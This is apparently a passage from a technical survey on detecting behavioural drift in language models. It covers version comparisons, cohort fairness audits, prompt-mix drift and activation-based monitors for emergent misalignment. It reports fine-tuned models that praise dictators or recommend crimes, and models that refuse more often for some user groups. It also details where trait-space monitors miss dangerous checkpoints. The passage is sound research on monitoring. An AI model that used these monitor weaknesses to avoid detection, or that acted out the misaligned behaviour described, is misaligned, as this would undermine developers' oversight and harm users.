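Sending identical prompts to both versions removes differences in difficulty and allows answers to be compared one by one. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points between March and June, but 27.9% of its answers changed. The average scores hid most of this change because the errors the update corrected offset the new ones it introduced. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their talk that a result may be an artefact of one prompt rather than a property of the model. Using identical prompts does not prevent this, so it helps to word each question in several ways and send every wording unchanged to both versions.

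The sampling settings also have to match, including the temperature, system prompt and length limit. The length limit should be high enough that neither version reaches it often.

A monitor can control for length or format by dividing the responses into groups, such as short and long answers, and comparing the versions within each group. The table shows two imaginary updates to the same model.

| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
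|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are short | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| Flattery in short answers | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Flattery in long answers | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Flattery overall | 10% | 14% | 10% |

Update A raises the overall rate of flattery only by making answers longer. Update B makes flattery more common in both strata, but it also shortens answers, so the overall rate doesn't change. Stratifying gives the more informative result in both cases, though it can remove a real effect. Answer length is itself an output of the model, and if update A lengthened answers by adding compliments, the extra length is part of the shift. The same stratum may also contain different questions for each version, since a version that is usually brief may write long answers only to hard questions. A monitor should therefore report the overall rates alongside the stratified ones.

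Measuring style separately also helps. Counts of words, headings and list items are simple and exact. For subtler features, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained an embedding model, described in *STYLEDISTANCE*, to place texts with similar styles close together regardless of subject. They had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences with the same content that differed in one of 40 features, such as formality, contractions or emojis. In their hardest test, the model had to place a text closer to one that shared its style than to one that shared its content. It succeeded in only 29% of cases, compared with 22% for the best earlier model, though it reached 72% for formality. A large distance on this measure may therefore still reflect a change of subject. None of the 40 features covers headings or bulleted lists, so a monitor has to count those directly.

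Normalising answers means removing differences in form before scoring, for instance by stripping code fences or ignoring capital letters. The gap between the raw and normalised scores shows how much of a change comes from formatting. In June, GPT-4's code scored 10% raw and 70% normalised. The raw score matters to a customer whose software runs the output directly, and the normalised score matters to someone who copies the code by hand.

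On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's opinions changed between March and June. They also ran each version twice as a form of null test, and 2.8% of the March answers and 7.0% of the June answers differed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes these repeat runs as the closest published counterpart of its own null test, but adds that neither Chen and colleagues' study nor several similar ones state the resolution of their measurements. The repeat runs show that the 27% is much more than random variation, but not whether a change in style or in substance caused it, because style doesn't change when the same version runs twice.

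### Generating and testing hypotheses

All these controls require a monitor to guess in advance which features might change. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use language models to propose the differences and then test each proposal on new data:

1. Group a large set of prompts by topic, and send the same prompts to the original and the altered model.
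2. Split the prompts in each group into two sets, one for proposing a difference and one for testing it.
3. Show a strong language model 20 responses from each model, and have it describe how they differ, with more attention to content than to style.
4. Give this description to a second language model, the discriminator, along with one new prompt and response at a time. Without knowing which model wrote the response, the discriminator scores from 0 to 100 how well it matches the description of the original model.
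5. Test whether the original model's responses tend to receive higher scores than the altered model's.

The AUROC measures how well these scores separate the two models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. To limit false alarms across 135 descriptions, the researchers use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a threshold of 0.05/135, the second with twice that, and so on. It then accepts every description up to the last one whose p-value is within its threshold. This limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted descriptions to 5%, which is less strict than limiting the chance of any false alarm.

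As a first check, Pope and colleagues told one copy of a model to answer as one of 36 personas, such as a Buddhist or someone who wants power. In every run, at least one description identified the persona from prompts on other subjects. This was an easy test, because the instruction applied to every response. They then examined three real alterations. The table gives the average number of accepted descriptions over three runs.

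| Alteration | Statements about values and personality (135 tested) | Sentences to complete (50 tested) | Questions about common misconceptions (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts in the weights | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Training to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The second alteration, a set of ten edits, had the most surprising side effects. One edit changed the answer to a question about where a man lived when he died to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards the model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union in response to unrelated prompts. It also became more willing to justify harm or deception, yet its scores on a standard test of how likely it is to answer "Yes" to statements about its values moved by only about 0.015 on average. The model trained to forget Harry Potter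 left more sentences incomplete and made more factual errors, but the effect was mild, with a highest AUROC of 0.644.

An accepted description can still be wrong in parts. Many descriptions combine several differences, and the discriminator can succeed by using only the most obvious one. After reasoning training, the model's agreement with narcissistic statements barely changed, yet the description for that topic reached an AUROC of 0.90. Its main claim was that the altered model turned the statements into step-by-step analyses, which is largely a difference in form. A monitor who wants to know whether the model's values have changed would need to test a description's claims about values separately, on responses rewritten in a common style.

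The settings also differed slightly, because the researchers let the model trained on reasoning write up to 196 tokens of reasoning first and then removed them. They limited the answers to 112 tokens, so they could not detect changes that appear later in a response. The number of discoveries also depends on the discriminator. For the edited facts, it averaged 29 across the three sets of prompts with the discriminator that Pope and colleagues chose, but 14 and 17 with two others.

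This method is likely to miss rare behaviours. If an update makes 1% of responses harmful, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none of them, so the first language model would usually have no harmful responses to describe. Even a perfect description would give an AUROC of 0.505, while the weakest differences that passed the test had an AUROC of about 0.57. Pope and colleagues add that the results depend on the choice of prompts. With only the statements about values and personality, they would have found no side effects of making a model forget Harry Potter.

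## How can behaviour be compared across user cohorts?

Two cohorts can have different refusal rates even when the model treats them alike, because they make different kinds of requests. Suppose a model refuses 10% of medical requests and 1% of coding requests, whoever sends them. If half of a hospital's requests are medical and half are about coding, the model refuses 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5% of them. If a tenth of a software company's requests are medical and the rest are about coding, the model refuses 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.9% of them. The hospital's refusal rate is nearly three times the software company's.

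The prompt mix can also hide unequal treatment. If the model refused 15% of the company's medical requests and 2% of its coding requests, the company's overall refusal rate would be 3.3%. That rate is still below the hospital's 5.5%, even though the model would refuse both kinds of request more often for the company than for the hospital. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

### Splitting a difference in two

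Let D_A(x) and D_B(x) be the prompt mixes of cohorts A and B, and let r_A(x) and r_B(x) be the rates at which the model shows the behaviour on prompt x for each cohort. The difference between the overall rates is then

R_A − R_B = Σ [D_A(x) − D_B(x)] · r_B(x) + Σ D_A(x) · [r_A(x) − r_B(x)]

The first sum is the prompt-mix part and the second is the same-prompt part. In the opening example the second sum is zero, so the prompt mix accounts for the whole gap of 3.6 percentage points.

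Now suppose the model refuses 12% of the hospital's medical requests instead of 10%, and nothing else changes. The hospital's refusal rate rises to 6.5% and the gap to 4.6 points, of which 3.6 come from the prompt mix and 1.0 from different treatment of the same prompts. If the difference in treatment is weighted by the company's prompt mix instead, it accounts for only 0.2 points and the prompt mix for 4.4. Both splits are correct, because extra medical refusals raise the overall rate more in a cohort that asks more medical questions. A monitor should therefore report which mix it used.

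Two cohorts seldom send identical prompts, so x usually stands for a category of prompts. The same-prompt part then includes the effect of any differences between the cohorts' prompts within a category. If the hospital's medical questions are about drug doses and the company's are about headaches, the model may refuse them at different rates even if the cohort itself has no effect.

Even when responses to the same prompt really do differ between cohorts, the outputs alone cannot show whether the difference comes from the model's weights, a hidden prompt or some other part of the service (Camargo, *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, 2026).

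### Matching, reweighting and replay

Matching pairs requests from one cohort with similar requests from the other and compares the responses within each pair. This works only if the paired requests are alike in everything that affects the behaviour. Embeddings can help find pairs on the same subject, but they can also place opposite instructions close together. Matching covers only the kinds of request that both cohorts send.

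Reweighting weights each of the company's requests by D_A(x)/D_B(x), so that the company's mix resembles the hospital's. A medical request then counts five times and a coding request 0.56 times, which raises the company's refusal rate from 1.9% to 5.5% and closes the gap. This method also requires both cohorts to send every kind of request, and it assumes that the categories capture every relevant difference. It reduces precision too, because half of the total weight now falls on a tenth of the company's requests. An estimate from 1,000 of them is only about as precise as one from 360 unweighted requests.

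A permutation test can condition on the prompt by shuffling cohort labels only among responses to the same prompt or category. In the opening example, a test that shuffled labels across all responses would find a significant difference, given enough data. With the restricted shuffle, the test would find one only at the chosen false alarm rate, provided that requests within a category are interchangeable.

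The monitor can also keep the prompt mix identical across cohorts by replaying the same prompt several times and changing only the user's stated identity, dialect, language or history. This assumes that the changed detail represents the cohort well, but real users differ in more than a name or a sentence of self-description.

### History and memory as part of the treatment

Two users may ask the same question after very different conversations. Treating the earlier conversation as part of the prompt and holding it fixed shows whether the model reacts to the group itself. A comparison of the answers the two groups actually receive should leave the histories as they are, because their influence is part of the effect being measured.

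In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added the same questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of tens of thousands of real conversations with users who had reported their age, gender and other attributes. Some differences between groups were statistically significant but small. For salaries, the significant gaps between the two most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571, while individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. In the other domains, at most 2.5 questions out of 50 had different answers.

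The researchers then compared pairs of users by group and by conversation topic. The table shows the average difference in the salary that Gemma 3 12B recommended to the two users in each pair.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two users from the same group who discussed the same topic differed by almost $1,500. A change of topic added about $180, and a change of group added between $3 and $14. Topic therefore mattered more than group, but most of the variation came from neither.

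Topics also differ between groups. Younger users talked more about job searches, which led the models to recommend lower salaries. But controlling for topic reduced the estimated influence of demographic features by only about 14%. The topic labels may be too coarse to remove more of that influence, since in one of the two datasets 22 clusters covered just 70% of the conversations.

*The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models on questions about emotions, with and without a user profile stored in memory, and counted how many answers changed. Some answers would also change between two runs without a profile, so a count like this needs a null test to measure how many.

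### Replaying a prompt with a different user

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, with and without a short user biography in front. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, against 3.6% with no biography. Adding a biography did not make GPT-4 or Llama 3 8B refuse more often, but on a test of common misconceptions all three models were less accurate for users described as less educated. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results.

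In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) replayed the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations to six models, changing only the user's name. They did not replay whole conversations, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

For each message, GPT-4o compared a response to a user with a typically female name with a response to a user with a typically male name. Without being told which was which, it judged whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man, or the reverse, would express a harmful stereotype. Chance alone can produce stereotypical pairs. If a model suggests teaching and engineering projects equally often to everyone, a quarter of the pairs will give teaching to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter will do the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted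 the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotypical pairs, which gives zero in this example.

On random English prompts the net rate was below 0.1% for every model, and the researchers found no significant differences in answer quality. But when users asked for a story, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. Rates were also about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's Memory as when it came from the user's custom instructions. The results for race are less certain than those for gender because GPT-4o's ratings agreed less well with people's. The correlation was 0.86 for gender and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names.

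*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) placed eight combinations of age, gender and nationality before otherwise identical requests so that researchers could separate the effects of the three attributes. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one field in the profiles of simulated survey respondents, and repeated runs with unchanged profiles to measure how large an effect chance alone produces. It calculated effect size by dividing the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts. With 100 respondents, unchanged profiles gave a value of about 0.09, so a changed field must produce a larger value to count as evidence. This measure can also exaggerate small effects. If a model shifts every respondent by nearly the same small amount, the standard deviation is close to zero and the ratio becomes very large.

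### Do different cues give the same answer?

A name, a dialect or a direct statement may signal the same group, but most studies use only one of these cues. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares names, dialect, earlier conversations and stated identity across 14.8 million prompts. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 and two smaller models for medical, salary and legal advice that should not depend on the user's race or gender.

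One study measured how far a cue about the user's race moved the answer to each prompt, compared with the answer given without a cue. The shifts had a correlation of 0.98 when the same type of cue signalled a Black user and a White user, but only 0.66 when different types of cue signalled the same race. Part of this difference may come from the added text itself, which could move the answers in the same way whichever group it names. A neutral addition of the same form would be a better baseline than no cue.

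The choice of cue also changed the conclusions about bias. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little or no average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and stated identity often produced a difference. Legal advice from GPT-5.2 favoured Black users with some cues and White users with others.

Research on dialect gives reason to distrust tests that rely on stated identity. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reported that models described African Americans favourably when a prompt named their race, but judged them negatively when only African American Vernacular English (AAVE) implied it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested both cues on two open-weight models, using the same 2,219 text-completion tasks for each cue. Refusals rose when users said they were Black and fell when the instruction was in AAVE, so two audits that each used only one of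 the cues would have reached opposite conclusions. However, the dialect appeared only in a short instruction that the researchers wrote with a language model's help, and a whole message from a native speaker might have a different effect.

The format of a test can affect refusal rates more than the dialect of the prompts does. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of AAVE prompts and 39% of Standard American English prompts when it received them separately, but 11% of the pairs when it received both versions together.

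Language can have an even larger effect. According to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 harmless English sentence-completion prompts about social groups but none of their Swahili counterparts. Comparing refusals this way assumes that the translated prompts make the same request and are equally offensive and ambiguous.

### Reading the model's assumptions about a user

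Activations encode the topic and wording of a request, so like refusal rates, they differ between cohorts that send different requests. Suppose medical requests score 2.0 on average along some direction and coding requests score 0.5. If medical requests make up 50% of the hospital's traffic and 10% of the company's, and the rest is coding, the hospital's average is 1.25 and the company's is 0.65, even if the model processes each request the same way whoever sends it. The decomposition, matching and reweighting used for refusals also apply to these scores.

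Replaying a prompt with only the name changed removes differences in topic, but changing the name always changes the activations at the name. A monitor can test whether the group matters by comparing the effect of swapping names between groups with the effect of swapping names within a group.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained probes to read what three open-weight models had inferred about a user's age, gender, race and socio-economic status. They built the conversations from templates so that they could control what the user said:

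1. The user either stated an attribute or gave no personal information.
2. The user then asked about six neutral or stereotyped interests, such as food or hobbies.
3. At several points, the researchers added the words "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and applied the probe to the resulting activations.

When users stated no identity, stereotyped interests moved the readings towards the associated group, especially for gender and race. In all three models, these interests could also override a user's stated gender, so a user who said he was a man but asked about clothing design might register as a woman. Steering with the probe's weights could push the models' internal representation back towards the stated identity.

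This sensitivity is a problem for cohort comparisons, because a cohort that talks more about clothing design may register as more female regardless of its members' gender. Garg tested how far wording alone could explain such readings in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026). A simple classifier that counted words and word fragments, with no access to activations, predicted users' attributes about as accurately as the probes that Yida Chen and colleagues published in 2024.

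| Attribute | Accuracy from wording alone | Accuracy of published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socio-economic status | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Language models had written those conversations to reveal each attribute. Garg notes that the result therefore does not show whether the model forms its own picture of the user.

Probes for user attributes score much lower on natural conversations than on explicit statements. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on explicit statements about the user. The probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements but 0.43 on natural conversations, where they were scored against the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on real users' conversations,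 and the best scores for predicting the users' reported attributes were about 0.4 with all groups included and 0.7 with two groups of equal size. A monitor that used such probes to sort users into cohorts would misclassify many of them, and the mistakes would probably depend on topic.

### Measuring drift in the prompt mix

Changes in the mix of prompts over time can also distort comparisons between model versions on live traffic, and providers often cannot read the requests to check for such changes. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which Microsoft uses to compare its test sets with real traffic while keeping the text private.

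A language model inside the protected system labels each request on 17 dimensions, such as intent, subject and formality. Software adds four more that need no judgement, such as language and word count. Only the labels leave the system. For each dimension, ProxyDrift computes the Jensen-Shannon distance d (the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence) between the live distribution P and the test set's distribution O.

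To put d on a common scale, ProxyDrift shuffles O's shares among the categories 50,000 times and averages the resulting distances from P. The alignment score is

alignment = 1 − d / (average shuffled distance), or zero if this is negative

Suppose 90% of live requests and 80% of test requests are about coding, and the rest are medical. The distance between the two distributions is 0.12. Shuffling the test shares leaves them unchanged half the time and otherwise swaps them to 20% coding and 80% medical, which gives a distance of 0.63. The average distance across shuffles is about 0.375, so the alignment is 1 − 0.12/0.375 = 0.68.

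Unlike a permutation test, this baseline gives no p-value or false alarm rate. It also fails when live requests are split evenly among the categories. If live traffic is half coding and half medical, a test set with 51% coding and 49% medical scores zero, because swapping the two shares leaves the distance unchanged. A monitor should therefore also check d and run a null test on two samples from the same week.

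ProxyDrift averages the dimensions, giving less weight to those that largely repeat each other. For requests to create Excel files in April 2026, Microsoft's hand-built test set had an alignment score of 0.284. A synthetic set of about 1,000 requests, sampled to reproduce the live distribution and its main dependencies, scored 0.917. This score is high partly because the sampler copies the distributions that the score compares.

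The Excel tool's average accuracy rating was 3.71 out of 5 on the synthetic set and 4.29 on the old set. Its reliability rating was 3.44 on the synthetic set and 3.85 on the old one. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set had inflated the scores. Some of the gap might instead come from how a language model phrases synthetic requests. A monitor could check this by reweighting the old set to match live traffic.

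The same distances can be used to compare two cohorts, and the labels can serve as categories for matching or reweighting. Two cohorts may match on each dimension separately but still differ in how the dimensions combine. For example, one may send formal legal questions and casual coding questions, while the other sends casual legal questions and formal coding questions. The labels are also imperfect. When the researchers generated requests from sets of labels and then labelled those requests again, the average mismatch between the original and new labels was 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after they had improved the categories.

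## How do trait directions in activations reveal a changed model?

If an update moves a model's average activation along the direction for a trait, such as giving harmful advice, the model may have become more likely to show that trait. A monitor who can read activations can measure this movement by sending the same prompts to the old and new versions, without generating or judging any text. Working out how much movement corresponds to a change in behaviour is harder.

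### Emergent misalignment as a test case

To check such a method, researchers need models whose behaviour has changed in a known way, such as models with emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Such a model may praise dictators or recommend crimes in response to questions unrelated to code (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the flawed code alone does not explain it. Fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice has a similar effect.

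In most of these studies, a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

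### Building a direction

A trait direction is the difference between the average activations with and without the trait, usually rescaled to a length of 1. The contrast can come from prompts or responses.

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used contrasting system prompts. For harmlessness, they wrote five that told the model to be safe and five that told it to disregard safety. They paired each prompt with the same 30 questions and recorded the activation at the last token before the model's answer.

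*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computed its direction from responses to 50 questions, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer. It averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer before taking the difference between the misaligned and aligned answers. The paper warns that the resulting direction may also encode differences in content or style. For example, if the misaligned answers are blunter than the aligned ones, an update that only makes the model blunter will also move its activations along the direction.

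Nadaf removed differences in wording by having the model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Nadaf repeated this for four subjects, including medicine and code, and found a set of directions shared across them. These overlapped by 18% with directions built the same way for writing style, compared with about 0.2% expected for random directions, so even this method does not completely separate the trait from style.

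### Projecting a new version onto the direction

Suppose activations have only two entries and the trait direction is (0.6, 0.8). On a fixed set of prompts, the old version's average activation is (2, 1) and the new version's is (2.5, 1.8). Their readings along the direction are:

old version: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.00

new version: 2.5 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 2.94

The shift is 0.94. The average activation moved by (0.5, 0.8), a distance of about 0.943, so nearly all the movement was along the direction. If the new average had been (2.8, 0.4), the activation would have moved slightly further, but the shift would have been zero, because the shift along a single direction doesn't measure movement at right angles to it.

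A large change mostly unrelated to the trait can still produce a sizeable shift. If the average moved by (5, −3), the shift would be 0.6 even though the total distance was 5.8. Researchers therefore often report the cosine between the movement and the trait direction, which is the shift divided by the distance. It is 0.996 in the first case and 0.10 in this one.

The shift also has no natural unit. The typical length of an activation differed by a factor of about 80 among the four models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, so they divided each shift by the length of the original model's average activation. In the example, that length is 2.24, which gives a scaled shift of 0.42.

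A matched benign fine-tune, meaning a control model given the same amount and kind of training on harmless data, is a better baseline for trait-direction readings than repeated runs of an unchanged model. The readings are taken from the prompt, before the model samples any tokens, so repeated runs should differ only by rounding errors. Almost any fine-tuning will move the activations by more than that.

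Researchers usually build the direction from the old version of a model and reuse it for the new one, which assumes the direction still represents the same trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this assumption for versions of a single model. Directions taken from early training checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B still changed the expected traits when researchers added them to the finished chat model's activations. Models with different architectures have different activation spaces, so each needs its own directions.

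### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, trait directions built from a model's own contrasting responses, and used them to monitor and predict changes in character during fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues followed the same procedure to build a vector for "evil". They generated 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses, kept the coherent pairs that showed the contrast, and took the difference between the average activations of the two sets.

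They then tested how well movement along this vector tracked misalignment in 468 model copies saved at different stages of fine-tuning. They called a copy dangerous if more than 6% of its scorable answers were misaligned. The AUROC was 0.939, so a dangerous copy usually scored higher than a safe one. A good threshold was harder to find. The detector they selected missed 8 of the 217 dangerous copies (3.7%) but flagged 64 of the 251 safe ones (25.5%). Two other ways of converting movement into a predicted misalignment rate reduced false alarms to 8.4% but missed 15% to 17% of the dangerous copies.

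Adding a persona vector to a model's activations can also cause the trait. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) built one for Qwen2.5-32B in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. When they added it to the original chat model's activations, the share of misaligned answers rose to 11.5%.

Removing the persona vector, however, did not reduce misalignment in a copy fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers about 21% of the time. Removing a direction built from that copy's own misaligned answers reduced the rate to about 10%. Drake and Eberstadt draw no firm conclusion from the persona vector's failure, because removal was most effective at the last layer, where it acts directly on the output. Still, it suggests that a model can become misaligned in a way that a given persona vector does not capture.

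Even a well-matched direction may explain only part of the behaviour. When Nadaf removed the shared directions from an already misaligned model, misaligned answers fell by 36%. Removing them throughout fine-tuning prevented misalignment entirely, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data.

### Trait-space monitoring

The main method of Nghiem and colleagues combines seven trait readings: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. It checks a model every ten steps during fine-tuning, using a saved copy called a checkpoint:

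1. Build the seven directions once, from the original model.
2. At each checkpoint, run 115 neutral prompts and average the activations at the last token of each prompt. The prompts range from technical questions to casual chat.
3. Project this average onto each direction, subtract the original model's reading and scale the result. This gives seven numbers.
4. Feed the seven numbers to a regressor, a program fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs, which predicts the share of misaligned answers.
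5. Raise an alarm if the predicted share exceeds 6%.

The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune four open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. For calibration, they used insecure code, bad medical advice, ordinary maths problems, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests. They fitted a separate regressor for each model. The 468 test checkpoints came from 36 runs on three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations.

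Using a random forest, a regressor that averages the predictions of many decision trees, the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%), with an AUROC of 0.989. With gradient boosting, another regressor, it missed 2.3% of the dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of the safe ones. Neither regressor was clearly better on the calibration data, so the low false alarm rate may be partly due to the choice of regressor.

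The alarm came before the measured rate crossed 6% in only four of the 24 runs that became dangerous. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioural test. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous.

The measured rates are noisy. Every checkpoint answered 72 questions once each, so about five misaligned answers were enough to cross the threshold. A model with a true rate of 6% would usually give between one and eight misaligned answers, so chance partly determined the labels near the threshold.

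The test was also easier than one would expect from the number of checkpoints. All 12 runs that stayed safe used the number sequences, which moved the activations only a little. All the dangerous runs used harmful advice, and so did part of the calibration data. When the researchers left medical advice out of the calibration and tested the monitor on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. One likely reason is that a random forest averages the rates in its calibration data, so it cannot predict a rate above the highest of them.

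The calibration data do not have to closely resemble the new data, as long as they include enough misaligned checkpoints. In a later test, the researchers removed all harmful advice from the calibration set but added a dataset that endorsed reckless sports. The monitor then missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs, compared with 68% without the sports data. A provider using this method therefore first needs to make some misaligned copies of its own model.

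### Comparison with simpler signals

Nghiem and colleagues gave the same task to predictors based on other measurements. The table shows one result for each type of input.

| Input to the predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait readings | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of movement in the calibration runs | 18.0% | 2.0% |
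| Main combination of the seven trait readings | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total distance moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The sparse autoencoder had only 256 features and a small training sample, so its result says little about larger ones.

The main combination of the seven readings, the one that varied most between runs, accounted for 78.6% of their total variation. As runs moved along this combination, harmlessness and helpfulness fell while power-seeking rose. It could not always distinguish safe from dangerous models. Two Llama runs moved almost equally far along it, but one model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The seven separate readings did differ between these two runs.

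The same kind of regressor did worse with seven arbitrary directions. It missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints with random directions and 36.9% with directions for traits unrelated to safety, such as formality, humour and warmth.

The trait names can be misleading, however. A fall in the honesty reading doesn't by itself show that a model lies more. The honesty direction alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints, even though the training data included risky financial advice and the test measured misalignment in general. The readings overlap, the most useful ones differed between models, and Nghiem and colleagues warn against treating them as separate measures of behaviour.

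### The benign control

Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the monitor responds to harmful content or just to fine-tuning. They used the sports dataset, which they had kept out of the original calibration and whose answers are first-person stories that endorse reckless behaviour. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious story for each prompt. The researchers fine-tuned each of the four models on 1,000 examples of either the reckless or the safety-conscious stories, with the same prompts and settings, and repeated this three times.

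The reckless stories produced misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, depending on the model, while the safe stories produced them at most 0.5% of the time. Yet the safe stories moved the seven activation readings 72% as far as the reckless stories did in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. A monitor that measured only distance could easily have flagged these harmless updates as dangerous.

The full monitor distinguished them much better. Across all 312 checkpoints, it missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. Four of the six misses were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints. GPT-4o wrote the safe stories from scratch, so the two sets may also differ in style, which may have helped the monitor.

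Longer harmless training can also cause false alarms. During 626 steps of fine-tuning on general instructions, an alarm based only on distance along the main combination flagged about 69% of checkpoints. The researchers then added the number of training steps as an input and included a long harmless run in the calibration. These changes cut the false alarm rate to zero for three models and 2.8% for the fourth, and the alarm still caught every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on financial advice.

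### When the monitor needs recalibration

A calibrated monitor can fail when the training setup changes. The table gives results for the random forest, with the alarm threshold at 6% before any adjustment.

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased system prompts for building the directions | 8.8% | 4.6% with a lower threshold |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 8.9% with a lower threshold |
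| Qwen 2.5 14B, using calibration data from the smaller models | 100% | 16.4% after refitting on its own runs |
| Phi-4 14B, using calibration data from the smaller models | 0% | 0% after refitting on its own runs |
| Fine-tuning that starts from an already misaligned model | 100% | No reliable setting found |

Paraphrasing the prompts barely affected how well the monitor ranked checkpoints by danger, with the AUROC falling from 0.989 to 0.984. The threshold was the main problem, because the same level of misalignment now gave a lower predicted rate. With full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, the AUROC was still 0.93, but the readings reached their final level within 10 steps instead of about 60. The lower threshold in the table is a best case, since the researchers chose it using the behaviour of the same test runs.

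The monitor has a more basic problem when the original model is already misaligned. It measures movement from that model, and further training may move the model very little. In runs that started this way, the monitor never raised an alarm before recalibration. After recalibration, at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 15%, it flagged every checkpoint, including the safe ones.

All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and most used one dataset at a time. A commercial update may combine many datasets with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own outputs. Nghiem and colleagues have not tested the monitor on such updates.

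### The fine-tuning method can change the direction of movement

Drake and Eberstadt found a case in which a monitor would be wrong to treat movement towards the misalignment direction as bad and movement away from it as good. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and measured how the chat model's activations moved relative to a direction built from misaligned and aligned answers.

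With LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, and in one run the cosine between its movement and the direction was +0.11. With full fine-tuning, 0.3% of answers were misaligned, and the cosine was −0.10. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the activations away from the direction by almost the same amount, with an average cosine over four runs of −0.065, compared with −0.073 for insecure code. The negative value therefore does not mean that full fine-tuning made the model safer.

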